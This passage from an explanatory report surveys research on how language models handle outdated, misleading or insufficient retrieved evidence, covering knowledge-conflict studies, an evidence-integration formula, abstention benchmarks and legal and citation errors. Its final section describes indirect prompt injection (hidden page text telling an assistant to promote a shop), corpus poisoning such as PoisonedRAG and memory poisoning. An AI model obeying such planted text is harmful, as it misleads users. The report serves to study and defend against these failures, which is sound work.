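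- Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models correctly answered 2025 on some days and wrongly answered 2022 on others.

Any of these answers could have come from an old page or from training data that predated the change. The switching between 2025 and 2022 doesn't show which, because the search may have returned different pages on different days, but a model can also give different answers from the same context.

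Full Fact was able to reconstruct the error in one case. On August 4, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. The total for the year up to August 1 was 14,526, including 2,316 arrivals in July. Subtracting the July arrivals from the total gives 12,210. Gemini must have retrieved recent figures, because its training data could not have included them. The figures were correct, but the result includes arrivals on August 1 as well as those from January to June, the period in the question.

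### Legal research tools

Commercial legal tools search collections of real cases and statutes, which should make them less likely to cite invented ones. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the marketing claims for such tools, including LexisNexis's promise of legal citations free of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose favourable results afterwards.

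Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Their definition of hallucination is broader than the usual one. It includes both incorrect answers, which misstate the law or a fact, and misgrounded answers. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* describes a misgrounded answer as one that states the law correctly but cites a source that does not support it.

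The Tarnwell example shows why these need different explanations. If an assistant correctly gives Tarnwell's limit as 30 days but cites the Outlet's page, which gives 14, its answer is misgrounded. The assistant can't have read "30 days" on that page, so it must have used its memory or another document and attached the wrong citation. If it answered "14 days" and cited the same page, it would have adopted neighbouring evidence, and its answer would be incorrect.

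Both answers cite a real page, and both would count towards the 17% to 33%. That range also includes errors unrelated to whether a case applies, such as misreading the right case, so it doesn't show how many answers relied on an overruled decision or one from the wrong state.

A misgrounded answer can cause harm even though its statement of the law is correct. A lawyer who copies the citation into a court filing would be relying on a real case that doesn't support the argument.

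The tests date from 2024. LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) criticized the first version of the study, published that May, for comparing LexisNexis's research tool with the wrong Thomson Reuters product. The later version added Westlaw's tool, the closer equivalent. By April 2026, the legal research site LLRX (2026) was advising readers to treat the results with caution because they seemed to describe older versions of the products.

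The researchers could classify the answers by reading the cited cases, but they had few ways to find out how the tools had produced the answers. *Hallucination-Free?* notes that the closed design of these systems makes the vendors' claims hard to assess.

### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when it withdraws its support for the findings, often because of serious errors or misconduct. A retracted paper resembles outdated evidence because it is a genuine document whose standing changed after publication. But its findings may never have been right, unlike Tarnwell's 2023 refund limit, which was once correct.

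Two studies used versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In the first, a team asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. The researchers noted that the model may not have recognised the retractions. The counts don't show whether ChatGPT found the papers through a search or remembered them from training.

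The second study is larger but tests something else. As The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports, Thelwall and his team collected 217 papers that journals had retracted or that contained disputed claims. They gave ChatGPT each title and abstract and asked it 30 times to rate the paper's quality. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or a serious concern, and most of the papers received high ratings.

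The researchers supplied the text themselves, so poor retrieval of the paper can't explain this result. An abstract doesn't normally include the later notice, so ChatGPT would have needed to remember it or look it up, and the prompt didn't ask about retractions. Thelwall, quoted in The Scientist, said the question was left out "because that's not what a user would do". The study shows that the model didn't warn users without being asked, but not that it would rely on these papers when answering a question about medicine or physics.

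Chatbots are unreliable when asked directly which papers have been retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, including the 50 most cited retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt, and asked them to identify the retracted ones. The chatbots gave different results when they received the same prompt again. The study tested whether chatbots recognise retracted papers, so it doesn't show how often they base answers on them.

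### What outside auditors cannot see

A citation is weak evidence of where an answer came from. In one answer about the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity listed 19 links but referred to only three of them in the text. Yle's journalists called some references "ceremonial citations" because they made an answer look well researched without supporting it.

An earlier study, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), found a related problem. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools sometimes cited a syndicated or copied version, or gave links that did not exist, even though the researchers had chosen excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

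A copy may have the same words as the original but a different date, or it may lack a later correction, so a reader who follows the link can't reliably tell whether the article is current. It's unclear from the test whether the tools' searches missed the original or the models picked the wrong result, and some of the publishers blocked the tools from their sites. All eight tools have changed considerably since then, so the test is mainly of historical interest.

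To trace an outdated answer, an auditor would need to know whether the product ran a search and which passages it passed to the model. The auditor would then have to repeat the question on the same version of the model, without the suspect passage. Outsiders can rarely do any of this, because companies don't normally disclose the full context and can change the model or the search system without notice.

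We therefore can't say how often deployed products adopt outdated or neighbouring evidence. The overturn rates from laboratory studies aren't a reliable estimate, because the researchers chose questions with a known conflict and made sure the model saw the misleading text. Ordinary users ask many questions whose answers haven't changed, and their searches may return only current pages. The companies that run these products are better placed to measure the rate, since they can record the retrieved passages and repeat a sample of questions without them.

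## Why are some wrong values more persuasive than others?

A wrong value is most persuasive when the model gave it a substantial probability, called its prior support, before reading any document. A page that gives Tarnwell's refund limit as 60 days is therefore more likely to mislead a model than one that gives 6,000 days, although both are wrong for 2025. The model's confidence in the right answer, the apparent source of the value and the wording of the task also affect how persuasive a wrong value is.

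### Values far from the truth

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions, with and without a document whose answer the researchers had altered. The questions covered drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. For doses, records and news, the researchers multiplied the true number by factors from 0.1 to 10. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so Miami might become Fort Lauderdale, the invented Marisole or Miameme, respectively.

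When a model answered correctly without the document and the document was wrong, Claude Opus gave the document's value in 31% of cases and GPT-4o in 61%. Models adopted the altered value less often when it was further from the true one and when they were more confident in their own answer. For every 10-point rise in the probability of a model's own answer, the adoption rate dropped by about 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

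These models are now several generations old, so their rates are mainly of historical interest. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of distance and familiarity. A dose slightly above the true one might persuade a model because it is close to the truth, or because similar doses were common in the training data.

### A formula for the effect of evidence

To separate these explanations, Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the prior support of each value before presenting it as evidence. They describe the effect of the evidence with this formula:

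*p*(*y*) ∝ *q*(*y*)<sup>1+*a*</sup> · exp(*φ*(*y*)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *y* is any possible answer, and *v* is the answer that the evidence proposes.
- *q*(*y*) is the prior support of *y*.
- *p*(*y*) is the probability of *y* after the model has read the evidence.
- 1 + *a* is the prior weight, which determines how much the model's earlier preferences still count.
- *φ*(*y*) is the tilt, the push that the evidence gives to an answer. It is zero for every answer except *v*.
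- ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

Comparing the proposed answer with the right one, *t*, removes the need for scaling:

*p*(*v*) / *p*(*t*) = ( *q*(*v*) / *q*(*t*) )<sup>1+*a*</sup> · exp(*φ*(*v*)).

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities with new evidence, corresponds to a prior weight of 1. It multiplies the earlier odds by the strength of the evidence. A weight between 0 and 1 first moves the earlier odds closer to even.

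Suppose a model was trained after Tarnwell published its 2025 policy. It assigns a probability of 0.70 to the right limit, 30 days, 0.20 to 60 days (a familiar error), and 0.002 to 90 days (a foreign error). A page then states one of the wrong limits with a tilt of 2, which multiplies the odds of that limit by about 7.4. The table shows the odds of each wrong limit against the right one.

| Limit on the page | Odds before the page | Odds after, weight 0.4 | Odds after, weight 1 |
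|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days (familiar error) | 0.29 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 90 days (foreign error) | 0.003 | 0.7 | 0.02 |

For the 60-day page and a weight of 0.4, the calculation is (0.20 / 0.70)<sup>0.4</sup> × e<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.61 × 7.39 ≈ 4.5.

The familiar error, 60 days, is more persuasive at both weights because it starts with better odds. But lowering the weight to 0.4 only roughly doubles its odds, while it raises the odds of the foreign error, 90 days, about 34-fold. After reading the page, a Bayesian model would assign almost no probability to the 90-day limit, whereas a model with a weight of 0.4 would assign it nearly as much as the right answer.

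### What the experiments measured

Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families in more than ten million trials. These covered eight domains: arithmetic, word problems, linear equations, logic puzzles, physics, molecular sequences, quantum mechanics and genetics. The main arithmetic test used nine of the models and worked as follows:

1. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each candidate answer without any evidence.
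2. They sampled 48 answers to each problem to find out how often the model was right and which wrong answer it gave most often.
3. They presented a candidate as a remark from the user or as the output of a tool. For example, a calculator might report 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127.
4. They compared the odds of the candidate against the right answer before and after. The rate at which the logarithm of the final odds rose with that of the earlier odds gave the prior weight.

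The weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model gave its earlier preferences less influence than Bayes' rule requires. In 51 pairings of a model with another domain, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. The weight also varied by domain within a single model, and for Llama 3.3 70B it was 0.64 in arithmetic and 0.17 in logic puzzles.

The apparent source of a value also affected how persuasive it was. In all nine models, the prior weight was lower when the value came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from the user (0.30 to 0.85). The models also adopted a user's wrong value more often when it was introduced with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is", although nothing in the prompt proved that the user had a calculator.

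Familiar wrong values were more persuasive than unfamiliar ones at a similar distance from the truth. The researchers compared each model's most common wrong answer with other wrong values about equally far from the truth. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own common error in 65% of trials and the other values in 6%. The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters adopted theirs in 99% of trials and the other values in 63% to 66%.

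However, these rates don't show how often a familiar error overturns a right answer. On 77% to 96% of the problems used in this comparison, depending on the model, the common error had more support than the truth before the model saw the evidence. So the evidence often reinforced a mistake the model was likely to make anyway.

The measured tilts ranged from 7 to 36, also much larger than the 2 in the Tarnwell example. Even a tilt of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100, which helps explain why some models adopted foreign errors so readily. Models often adopted values that they rejected in a separate check, so a strong tilt does not mean that the model would judge the value correct.

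The formula is an approximation because it assumes that a message shifts the model only toward the proposed answer, when some of the shift was toward nearby values, including the right one. The tasks were synthetic, with exact answers and short messages as evidence, so the measured weights may not apply to a model reading web pages.

### Why the same evidence can help or harm

The effect of wrong evidence can depend on whether the model would have solved the problem without it. Kawada and Kellis tested this with near misses, which are wrong values close to the right answer. On problems that the models almost never solved unaided, a near miss raised the share of right answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. It lowered the share from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems that they usually solved, and from 100% to 40.8% on those they always solved.

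The improvement may occur because values near the wrong one become more likely. If a model has little information about the answer, a wrong value close to the correct one can move its answer closer. A model that would already answer correctly gains little from this and may switch to the wrong value.

This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that confident models adopt wrong values less often. A competent model may adopt fewer wrong values, but it also starts with more correct answers that they could replace.

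Whether a source helps on balance depends on how often it is right. Let *G* be the model's accuracy without the source, *P*<sub>+</sub> its accuracy when the source gives a right answer, and *P*<sub>−</sub> its accuracy when the source gives a wrong one. If right answers from the source help more than wrong ones, the source improves accuracy only when its reliability exceeds

*r* = ( *G* − *P*<sub>−</sub> ) / ( *P*<sub>+</sub> − *P*<sub>−</sub> ).

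Suppose a search returns the right refund policy 70% of the time. A weak model answers 10% of questions correctly unaided, 90% with the right policy and 5% with a wrong one. The search helps this model if it returns the right policy more than about 6% of the time, so here it raises the model's accuracy to 64.5%. A strong model answers 90% correctly unaided, 98% with the right policy and 30% with a wrong one. It benefits only if the search is right more than about 88% of the time, so the same search lowers its accuracy to 77.6%.

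In eight of the nine models, Kawada and Kellis found a single level of competence above which near misses did harm. This threshold ranged from a 16% to a 47% chance of solving the problem unaided. They measured competence separately for each problem, so the same source can help a model on one question and harm it on another.

Models can still benefit from consulting imperfect sources. The researchers estimated that, for every model, always consulting a source that was right 80% of the time was better than never consulting it. Always consulting it was at most 9.5 points less accurate than correctly choosing whether to consult it at each level of competence. That estimate assumes that problems across the tested range of competence are equally common and that the source's errors are near misses.

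### Does familiarity make outdated answers persuasive?

Outdated answers may be persuasive partly because they are familiar. An outdated answer was once correct, so it may appear many times in the training data, perhaps more often than its replacement. A model would then give it considerable probability before reading the context, as with the 60-day limit in the example.

This is an inference from the formula. Kawada and Kellis used problems whose answers don't change over time, and did not compare outdated values with values that were never true.

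Familiarity is probably not the whole explanation. In the tests by Ouyang and colleagues, models that mostly declined to answer without a passage usually answered wrongly when given only an outdated one. They may already have given the old answers some weight even when they declined, but they did not need to be confident in an answer to adopt it.

Training can also work against an outdated answer. The texts that made the *Chevron* doctrine familiar to a model may include reports that the Supreme Court overruled it. A single probability for each answer doesn't show whether the model also learned when that answer stopped being right.

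A direct test could compare Tarnwell's outdated 60-day limit with a 45-day limit it never had. Researchers would first measure how likely the model is to give each limit without seeing a page, then show it two pages that are identical except for the limit. If models adopted 60 days more often, but showed no such preference between outdated and invented values that were equally likely beforehand, familiarity would explain the difference.

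### Why earlier studies found models both stubborn and compliant

Early studies of knowledge conflicts seemed to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two of them. In the work of Longpre and colleagues, models kept their memorised answer in about 47% of cases, while in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie and colleagues, 2024), models followed a contradicting text about 96% of the time.

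The quality of the texts may explain much of this difference. Longpre and colleagues replaced only a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage often still fitted the original name. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the new answer throughout. In the formula, a more coherent passage would have a stronger tilt.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested coherence, which Jeripity Venkata did not, using 31 models and false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London." Replacing the single sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 19 points.

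The conversation and the instructions also affect how persuasive a wrong value is. Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, and gave them a one-sentence document with a wrong answer. In one condition, the models saw only the document and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer before a "new source" contradicted it. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the models were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often they gave the document's answer, in percent. Subjects are classified as obscure or well known by their Wikipedia page views.

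| Model | Document only, obscure | Document only, well known | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, well known | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

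Given only the document, four of the five models nearly always followed it, even on well-known subjects. Once their own answer was in the conversation, all but Gemini resisted it much more often on well-known subjects than on obscure ones. Gemini kept following the document, but it also resisted when told to use its own knowledge. When instead told to rely only on the document, all five models followed it every time.

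DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of the cases where its own answer was in the conversation, so its lower rates there partly reflect hedging. The last column appears to leave out these cases. Across all 100 questions, the paper's separate rates by popularity imply that Claude followed the document 5% of the time and DeepSeek 63%.

The effect of popularity also varies between models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models relied more on memory for frequently mentioned countries, but Qwen3 32B, the largest, did not. They also found that rephrasing the question could change the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. The results of a study that uses a single phrasing may therefore depend as much on that phrasing as on the model.

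The same model can rely too heavily on a passage in one task and too little in another. *Task Matters* tested this by giving models the same passages with different instructions. The passages contradicted the models' own answers, some plausibly and others implausibly. For instance, if a model's answer was that debris from an asteroid impact had caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

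When the task was to answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. It followed passages it should have ignored, especially plausible ones. When the task was to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage. Here it relied on its memory instead of the passage.

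The scores measure agreement with the model's original belief or with the passage, depending on the task, so a lower score does not always mean the answer is further from the truth. The plausible passages came from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer.

GPT-5.2's drop to 33.7% does not necessarily contradict GPT-5.5's strong resistance when Jeripity Venkata told it to use its own knowledge, because the two studies used different models and questions. GPT-5.2 was also given a full passage, rather than only a short assertion and a warning about errors, as GPT-5.5 was.

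### Wrong answers repeated in a conversation

A model's own earlier replies can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. If Tarnwell's assistant answers "60 days" and the customer asks again, the first answer is now part of the context. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram et al., 2026) studies what happens when such an error stays in the conversation uncorrected.

On 43 problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 39% when a wrong answer was added to the conversation as the user's suggestion, and by 37% when it was presented as the model's own earlier replies.

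Repeating a wrong reply generally lowered performance further. In tests of three small open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, average performance fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong reply and by 24% to 62% after five, depending on the model.

A planted error could influence a model even if the model was not already likely to make it. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers picked the wrong option to plant at random. After ten repetitions on a set of difficult science questions, 75% to 99% of the wrong answers from seven small models matched the planted option. Chance alone would give about a third, because each question had three wrong options.

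Answering a question accurately without the planted errors also gave little protection against them. Accuracy before and after seeing the errors was only weakly correlated, and the correlation generally weakened as the number of repetitions grew.

A low prior weight could produce this pattern. According to Kawada and Kellis, a second message acts on the probabilities that the first has already changed. If the prior weight is 0.4, the original preferences therefore have a weight of only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 after two messages. If two different sources in the Tarnwell example each proposed 90 days with a tilt of 2, the odds of that limit against 30 days would rise from 0.7 after the first message to about 6.4 after the second. In a Bayesian model that treated the sources as independent, the odds would still be below 0.2 after both messages.

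This explanation is uncertain because Kawada and Kellis tested only two messages, and only in arithmetic. They also found that a second message added less than the first when both proposed the same answer, and that an exact repeat had much less effect than a distinct second message. In the study by Nam and colleagues, by contrast, the repeated answer appeared as the model's own reply to the same request. The models may have been continuing a pattern in the conversation, which the formula does not describe.

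In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, a model was usually less likely to adopt a wrong value from a document when its own answer was already in the conversation. If Tarnwell's assistant has already answered "30 days", that reply may make it less likely to adopt the wrong value from the 2023 page. But if it has already answered "60 days", the same tendency could make it less likely to correct the mistake using the 2025 page.

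## What does a model do when the context lacks the answer?

When told to abstain (decline to answer if the evidence doesn't settle the question), even small models rarely answer if the context lacks the answer. But if one passage gives a wrong answer, the same models often repeat it despite the instruction.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the text supplied with a question is enough to answer it. The paper defines a context as sufficient for a question if there is an answer that is plausible given the information in the context. If the context supports several answers, it must also show which one fits. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

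The definition doesn't require *A*′ to be true, so a system can check sufficiency without knowing the right answer. A sufficient context can still be wrong. The forged Tarnwell page is sufficient for the customer's question, and so is an undated copy of the 2023 policy. If the copy shows its date, it is insufficient for a careful reader who is asked about 2025.

People used this definition to label 115 difficult questions and their contexts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, gave the same label in 93% of cases. Jain and Garimella report in *Knowing What's Missing* that simple prompts for judging sufficiency work on factual questions but often fail on questions that require inference. They propose first asking the model what information is missing.

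Joren and colleagues then had five models answer the 115 questions. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

| Model | Sufficient context (63 questions) | Insufficient context (52 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84 / 2 / 14 | 10 / 50 / 40 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 5 / 13 | 23 / 62 / 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 / 11 / 3 | 10 / 54 / 37 |
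| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78 / 5 / 17 | 8 / 73 / 19 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71 / 3 / 25 | 10 / 56 / 35 |

When the context was insufficient, the models abstained at least half the time but still gave wrong answers to 15% to 40% of the questions. Adding retrieved passages could also make a model abstain less often. In one comparison, Claude abstained on 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them. These models all date from 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

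### Missing and misleading evidence

A context can lack the right answer because it contains no answer or because it contains a wrong one. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared the two using the same questions. Each question came with five passages, in four conditions:

- **Supportive:** all five passages support the right answer.
- **Degraded:** three support it, and the other two are distractors.
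- **Missing:** all five are distractors.
- **Misleading:** one supporting passage has a wrong answer in place of the right one, and the other four are distractors.

Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and half from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from two passages. The misleading condition covers only the 532 questions for which the software could make a clean replacement. In a passage about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", it replaced Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. In another, it changed the date of Mount Etna's last eruption from 2017 to 1997.

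Three small models received a prompt to answer only from the context and to abstain if it was insufficient. The table shows the percentage of questions they answered anyway. Both conditions used the same 532 questions.

| Model | Questions | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Natural Questions | 1.0 | 43.1 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | HotpotQA | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 0.0 | 74.3 |
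| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 0.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 0.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.0 | 19.4 |

The average in the misleading condition was 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted value and only 3% were right.

The instruction covers only whether the context contains enough information, not whether a name given there is correct. The model abstains when no passage names a singer for the song. When a passage names Anne Archer, the context does contain enough information to answer, and it would count as sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. Setiawan also told the models to reason step by step about sufficiency before deciding, but this lowered the average only to 37.8%.

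The models did worse on Natural Questions than on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a replacement in HotpotQA often breaks the link between two facts, which a model can notice without knowing the right answer.

A model that answered "Anne Archer" was following the prompt, which told it to use only the context. The models could also rarely have answered correctly from memory, since they got only 12% of these questions right without passages. The experiment therefore shows the limits of the instruction more clearly than it shows poor judgement by the models. It doesn't show how larger models would behave.

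Outdated passages seem to have a similar effect on a larger model. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B mostly declined to answer when given no passages but rarely declined when given an outdated one.

### A wrong hint with and without evidence

A definite value can discourage abstention even when no document supports it. Besides its nine-question test, *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* includes a much larger experiment with four open models and 709 questions. Each model first answered without any evidence, and the researchers kept its wrong answers. They then asked again in a conversation that already contained the wrong answer as the model's own confident reply, and supplied one of four levels of evidence:

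- **None:** no passages.
- **Neutral:** passages on the topic without the right answer or the hinted one.
- **Partial:** passages from documents relevant to the question, but not from those that contain the right answer.
- **Complete:** passages from all the relevant documents, including the right answer.

The table shows how often the models repeated the hinted answer, as a percentage of all responses.

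| Model | None | Neutral | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 95.4 | 37.9 | 26.2 | 2.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 96.6 | 88.9 | 75.3 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.8 | 50.0 | 29.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.6 | 63.0 | 35.9 | 3.0 |

Across the four models, the rate was 9.1% with complete evidence (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 10.4%). Weighted by each model's number of questions, the other rates average about 44% with partial evidence, 63% with neutral evidence and 89% with none.

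The 9.1% comes mostly from Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, which accounted for about six in seven of the cases where a model followed the hint even though it had complete evidence. The other three models followed it in 3% of such cases or fewer. Nemotron almost never abstained, and its accuracy with complete evidence fell from 73.2% without a hint to 57.2% with one.

A hint can lead a model to answer a question on which it would otherwise abstain. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when given neutral evidence and no hint. With the hint added, it gave the hinted answer on 160 of them and still abstained on 190.

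When a user insisted on a wrong answer and asked GPT-OSS-120B to confirm it, the model's accuracy with complete evidence fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. It adopted the user's answer in only 4.7% of cases. More often it abstained, which avoided confirming a false claim but failed to give the right answer, even though the passages contained it.

Each hint was a wrong answer the model had already given, so the model might have repeated some of these mistakes without a hint. However, in the nine-question test with neutral evidence, no model gave the answer later used as a hint more than twice in 18 responses without the hint. The complete passages had to contain the right answer but not necessarily every step needed to derive it, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

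A search agent's context can lack the answer even when the search finds the right page. In a separate test on about 25 questions, the researchers put a page with the answer at the top of the first search results. Qwen3.5 and Nemotron still opened a page with the answer in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the passage with the answer directly in the context raised accuracy further, but in 19 of 51 such runs Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer. A user might mistake the missing answer for caution, although the agent had the evidence it needed.

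### Questions covered only in part

Evidence often falls between sufficient and insufficient. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes the Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (Zhang and Wu, 2026), which grades evidence on five levels, including partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer. Mohammadi reports that Zhang and Wu found that models answer too often when the evidence conflicts.

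The context may also answer only part of a question. A customer might ask Tarnwell's assistant how long the refund period is, who pays for return postage and whether a used tent qualifies. If the policy covers only the first two points, the assistant should answer those and say that it can't answer the third. Joren and colleagues would call this context insufficient, but a single label for the whole question doesn't show which parts can be answered.

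Mohammadi scored each part separately in a pilot with 30 cases about immigration, studying abroad and software. The reference material sometimes suggested a conclusion it didn't support. In one case, it said that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same healthcare rights as the visa holder. A reader might conclude that healthcare is then free for the whole family, but the material didn't mention what the surcharge pays for.

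Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim for 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material and point out any gaps lowered these rates to 0% and 6%. The original rates therefore mostly reflect how the models behave without guidance rather than the limits of their ability. The instruction had a small drawback for Llama, which then failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

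The remaining errors mostly made the material sound more certain than it was. For instance, according to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but a model asked whether job sites allow bots answered only "no". Such errors are hard to count. In answers written with the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge found unsupported additions in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers.

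The pilot supports Setiawan's result for missing evidence. Because it treated all its reference material as correct, it didn't test whether the instruction would protect against an outdated figure in the parts that material covered.

### Right answers lost by abstaining

In tests by Joren and colleagues on three standard datasets, the three larger models answered 33% to 61% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Many of these answers came from memory, but the models could also guess the answer to a yes-or-no question or use a passage to fill a gap in their memorized knowledge. A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose these correct answers.

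A model that abstains whenever the context is insufficient can lose many right answers. On MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions combine two to four facts, the context was insufficient for 55.4% of questions. GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those correctly, and 83.4% of the questions with sufficient context, so it was right on about 71% of all questions. If it had abstained on every question with insufficient context, it would have been right on only about 37%. It would have lost nearly half of its right answers to avoid wrong answers on at most 21% of questions.

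Strict abstention looks much better on the 115 labelled questions, where Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 5 right answers and 21 wrong ones when the context was insufficient. Those questions were chosen to depend on the context, so the model's memory helped less. Memory may also help less with facts that have changed, because it may be out of date.

Joren and colleagues combined a label for whether the context was sufficient to answer the question with the model's confidence to decide when it should abstain. This raised the share of correct answers among those the models gave by 2% to 10%. Training a model to abstain was less successful. They trained Mistral 7B on MuSiQue examples after replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know", all for questions with insufficient context. The model then abstained on 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8% before training, and gave more wrong answers. *Do Retrieval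 Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that one training method reduced unnecessary refusals while another increased them, and that better refusals did not always make answers more accurate.

Even a simple instruction to abstain can make a model withhold correct answers. In Setiawan's supportive condition, the instruction lowered the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers that became abstentions, 173 had been correct. The other 205 had not exactly matched the accepted answer, though some were close.

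Catching misleading passages made the models abstain far more often on questions that the passages fully supported. Setiawan had each model answer once from the passages and once from memory, and abstain if the two answers disagreed and it was reasonably confident in the one from memory. This lowered the share of questions with misleading passages that the models answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but they then answered only 33.4% of fully supported questions. A second check used a separate model to test whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. It did about as well on questions with misleading passages (14.0%) and let the models answer more of the fully supported ones (54.7%), but it could not catch a wrong answer that appeared in both the model's memory and the passage.

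When the passages fully supported the answer, the model's unreliable memory caused most of the loss. For Llama on Natural Questions, the second check rejected 30.5% of the answers that the model had got right from supportive passages. When Setiawan gave the check the true answer instead of the remembered one, it rejected only 1.1%. A real system could not make this substitution, because it would already need to know the answer.

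## How does this relate to prompt injection and context poisoning?

Prompt injection, context poisoning and outdated evidence all depend on a model's tendency to rely on text simply because it is in the context. They differ in who put the text there, whether it is false and how the problem could be detected, so a defence that works against one may do nothing against another.

### Attacks on pages, collections and notes

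An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material a model will read, such as a web page or an email. Greshake and colleagues described the attack in 2023. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) summarises it as a way to exploit a system remotely through content the system can retrieve. For example, a user might ask an assistant only to compare camping shops, but a page it reads might contain hidden text telling any assistant to recommend one of them, and the assistant might obey.

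Corpus poisoning plants documents in the collection that a system searches. These documents can mislead a model by presenting a false answer as evidence, so they don't need to contain instructions. Much later research builds on PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2025. According to Qazi and colleagues, the attack succeeded against GPT-4 in 90% to 99% of cases after adding five passages for each targeted question. The attacker needs to get text into the collection but doesn't need access to the model. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) point out that a collection may include public web pages, uploaded files and other material that the system's owner doesn't fully control.

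Attackers can also insert unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory, which Microsoft (2026) calls memory poisoning. The assistant then treats them as its user's own preferences, so they can affect later conversations.

### Five cases compared

The table sets these attacks beside the innocent errors that earlier sections described. All the examples are invented.

| Case | Example | Does anyone intend harm? | Is the text false? | What the model does wrong | What could notice it |
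|---|---|---|---|---|---|
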